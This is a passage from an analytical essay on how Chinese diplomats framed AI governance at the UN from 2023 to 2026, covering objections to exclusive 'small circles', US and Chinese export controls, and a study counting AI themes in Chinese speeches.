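Some accounts wrongly credit Zhang with phrases that appear in the official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). In it, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. China also opposes creating barriers and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for sanctions that a government imposes without the Security Council's authority.

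The ministry's Chinese version of the Initiative repeats part of Zhang's accusation almost word for word. Zhang said 恶意阻挠他国技术发展 ("maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development"), and the Initiative changes only "technological" to "artificial intelligence" (恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展). The English version leaves out "maliciously", which weakens the resemblance. The Chinese text also uses 排他性集团 ("exclusive groups" or "blocs") where Zhang said "small circles". 集团 is more formal and suggests an organised alliance rather than a clique.

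The Initiative drops Zhang's phrase "certain developed countries", as one would expect in a document that China wanted other governments to endorse. But it is more specific about the offence, because it refers to the AI supply chain. That chain consists largely of chips and the machines that make them, and the American export controls were the most prominent measure disrupting it. The Initiative therefore fits the chip controls better than the July speech does, though neither mentions them.

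*Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, published in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, treats the passage as criticism of the West. That is a fair interpretation, but the article also runs the two sentences together, as if the monopolies and coercive measures drew the ideological lines. China made two separate complaints, one about choosing partners by their political system and one about economic pressure.

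Chinese officials kept varying the wording after that. In the statements below, they criticised the United States by name only once.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Wording in English | Criticised by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Fu Cong, to reporters | "these sanctions" | United States |
| December 2024 | Fu Cong, Security Council | "small cliques that target certain countries" | Nobody |
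| September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu, Security Council | "high fences around a small yard" | Nobody, as reported |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, Shanghai | "a solo performance by any single country" | Nobody, as reported |
| September 2026 | Fu Cong, Security Council | exclusive "small circles" | Nobody, as reported |

### Standards and rules, 2024 and 2025

On 1 July 2024, Fu Cong, Zhang's successor at the UN, criticised the United States by name when speaking to reporters. The US Treasury had just published draft rules that would ban some American investments in Chinese AI and require investors to report others. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," Fu said, according to Arab News, and he urged Washington to reverse its decision. The same day, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory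 business environment", and Fu argued that the US investment limits were contrary to this.

He also predicted that they would "divide the world" over AI standards and rules. He didn't explain how, but presumably he meant that Chinese companies cut off from American money and technology would build their own systems, which might follow different technical standards from American ones. The United States went ahead anyway, and its final investment rules took effect in January 2025.

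In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a UN meeting that the world has only "one set of rules", with the UN at its core. He also warned that countries which judge others only by their own values create "artificial divisions and obstacles". *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) quotes the speech in English translation.

Zhang's accusation in 2023 had been mostly about obstruction, but Fu put rule-making first when the Council discussed AI on 19 December 2024, with the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in the chair. In the UN Security Council's English record, he says that "a handful of countries" should not determine how the world governs AI. He then opposes rules that a few countries impose on others, as well as small cliques and ideological barriers, before turning to decoupling and "small enclaves with high walls", another English version of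 the small yard and high fence. He still complains about access, saying that such barriers undermine every country's right to use new technologies.

Fu did not mention the latest export restrictions. On 2 December Washington had restricted exports to China of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the next day Beijing had banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Fu instead recalled Xi's recent meeting with President Biden in Lima, where the two leaders had agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. He may not have wanted to spoil that with a quarrel about chips. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, was much more direct. He named the US Bureau of Industry and Security and a Russian facial-recognition company that the bureau had just blacklisted, and he pointed out that an American-sponsored resolution on AI had promised a non-discriminatory business environment.

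China's language became more ambitious in July 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists call something a public good, such as street lighting, when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Advanced AI doesn't fit that definition, since companies charge for it and governments restrict it. The phrase makes more sense as a claim about how countries ought to treat AI.

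Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu repeated China's criticism of the "high fence" at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him condemning it along with "artificially imposed technological barriers" and describes him as "clearly referencing U.S. export controls and related measures". News reports offered no such explanation when Zhang used very similar language in July 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), again omits the slogan and reports Ma opposing only "unilateralism and protectionism".

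The next day Ma spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN forum open to every country. He concentrated on rules, partly because governance was the forum's subject. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) said that all countries were entitled to contribute to decisions about AI on an equal footing, and that governance could not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

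The American position had also changed. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. This made it harder to accuse the United States of writing international rules in a closed group, because it no longer seemed to want such rules. But according to CSIS, the Trump administration hoped to set standards by exporting American AI. Countries that build their services on American chips and models will tend to follow American practice even without signing an agreement, so China could still complain about who was setting the rules.

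### Taking sides in 2026

At least some Chinese scholars now discuss small circles mainly as a problem of rule-making. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji's 2026 article on the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程*, discusses competition over technology and competition over rules separately. It puts exclusive small circles under rules, in a sentence about "some countries" that also draw ideological lines. That sentence combines Zhang's phrase with one from the Initiative. The article then names the United States and quotes Kratsios.

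In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping warned against domination by one country and called for a "symphony of global cooperation" instead of a solo. He did not mention a circle in the passages that Ng and Chan quoted. He also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings.

Shortly before the conference opened, China and 29 other countries, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China had proposed it a year earlier, and Ma had presented it at the UN as a response to the wishes of the Global South. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that the organization could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica.

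Pax Silica is an American-led framework for cooperation on AI supply chains, launched in late 2025. By July 2026 its signatories included Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. It resembles Zhang's "small circle" more closely than the G7's 2023 talks on AI principles did, because it brings America's partners together to cooperate on the supply of technology. But because India and the Philippines have signed it, Beijing can't easily describe it as a club of developed countries.

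The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules to cap how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The rules would have given China's complaint on behalf of developing countries far more substance than it had when Zhang spoke, but the Trump administration dropped them that May. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026. Even so, Ng and Chan reported that July that American-led restrictions had blocked China from some of the world's most advanced technologies.

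Fu repeated Zhang's exact phrase, 排他性小圈子 ("exclusive small circles"), in the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Xinhua reported that he objected to piecing together such circles in science and technology and forcing countries to take sides. He said this slows technological progress everywhere and harms small and medium-sized countries in particular. He said it could also split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security.

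Fu based this on every country's right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, whereas Zhang had asked for equal access to them. In 2023 China was complaining largely as a customer whom suppliers had turned away. By 2026 it also had plenty of AI to sell, so free choice mattered more to it, and Fu was speaking partly for a supplier that did not want Washington to scare off its customers. At the Shanghai conference Huawei showed a powerful AI computing system, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said would be the world's largest open-source model. According to Ng and Chan, people in much of the developing world see Chinese open-source models as appealing and often cheaper than American ones.

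### How often Chinese diplomats attack the West over AI

In a study for the University of Lodz in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło tried to measure what Chinese diplomats talk about at the UN. They collected 794 Chinese-language documents containing speeches from 2024 and 2025, and used text-analysis software to sort passages into seven themes, one of which was AI. Then they counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each of the other six. Of the 412 pairings they found, 165 were with development and only 7 were with "hegemony and West".

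Chinese diplomats seldom raised hegemony or the West on any subject, so the figure of 7 is less striking than it looks. The last column below gives a rough estimate, calculated from the study's figures, of how the 412 pairings would have been divided among the themes if AI had appeared with each theme in proportion to how common that theme was.

| Theme | Passages on the theme | Pairings with AI | Pairings if proportional |
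|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2,764 | 165 | 140 |
| Society | 1,939 | 36 | 98 |
| Security | 1,930 | 54 | 98 |
| Governance | 645 | 121 | 33 |
| Economy | 619 | 29 | 31 |
| Hegemony and West | 232 | 7 | 12 |

Governance stands out most, with nearly four times as many pairings as expected from its share of the passages. That fits the speeches' growing emphasis on rules, though the UN also held many meetings about AI governance in those years.

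The study is more convincing on how rarely Chinese diplomats name the United States when they discuss AI. Adding references to the United States raised the "hegemony and West" theme to 648 passages but produced only one more pairing with AI. That made 8 pairings in total, compared with about 31 if they had been proportional.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China keeps AI outside "direct power rivalry narratives". That goes too far if their coding missed criticism of unnamed states, which it may well have. They don't print their rules for assigning passages to themes. Fu's December 2024 sentence about small cliques doesn't contain "hegemony", "West" or "United States", so a keyword search for those terms would miss it, though a person reading for meaning would probably count it. They quote the passage as criticism of the West and describe China's critique as "clear, albeit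 implicit". Their figure of 7 is therefore probably a minimum.

The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The text gives 196 passages on hegemony and the West, while the table gives 232. The text later gives 415 as the total before the United States was included, but this is probably the number of references to the United States, since 415 and 232 add up to 647, one short of 648. Using 196 instead of 232 would lower the proportional figure from 12 to about 10, which changes little.

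### China's own controls and its own organisation

On 16 October 2026, about three weeks after Fu defended every country's right to choose its AI, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

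This is hard to reconcile with the Initiative, in which China opposed creating barriers to AI development. Under the draft, a foreign government could use a restricted Chinese model online but would need Beijing's permission to run it on its own computers, which it might want to do to protect its data or ensure that nobody could switch the service off.

China had already used controls much like the American ones. In October 2025 it announced licence rules for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would review applications case by case if the buyer meant to use the goods for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. It suspended the rules weeks later as part of a truce with Washington.

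The commerce ministry defends the 2026 draft by saying that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is a real concession, because developers abroad could keep using Chinese models they have already downloaded. It does less for unreleased models, because companies could still need a licence to export them, even if the process is simpler. Preventing misuse is a reasonable aim, but Washington gave a similar reason for its 2022 chip rules, and Zhang called reasons of that kind "pretexts".

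China has a better defence of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its officials have objected to exclusive groups, and Fu told the Council that more countries were welcome to join what he called an open platform. Joining the organisation does not in itself deny anyone else access to chips or models. Ma hoped that the organisation and the UN's Global Dialogue would strengthen each other.

Still, in the 2023 Initiative China had supported discussing an international AI institution "within the United Nations framework", and it then founded one through a separate agreement with 29 partners. An open invitation also doesn't guarantee members an equal say, which depends on who approves new members, who pays and how members vote. Fu did not address these points in Xinhua's account. He complained about forcing countries to take sides, so a good test would be whether a government can belong to both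 the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica without Beijing or Washington punishing it.
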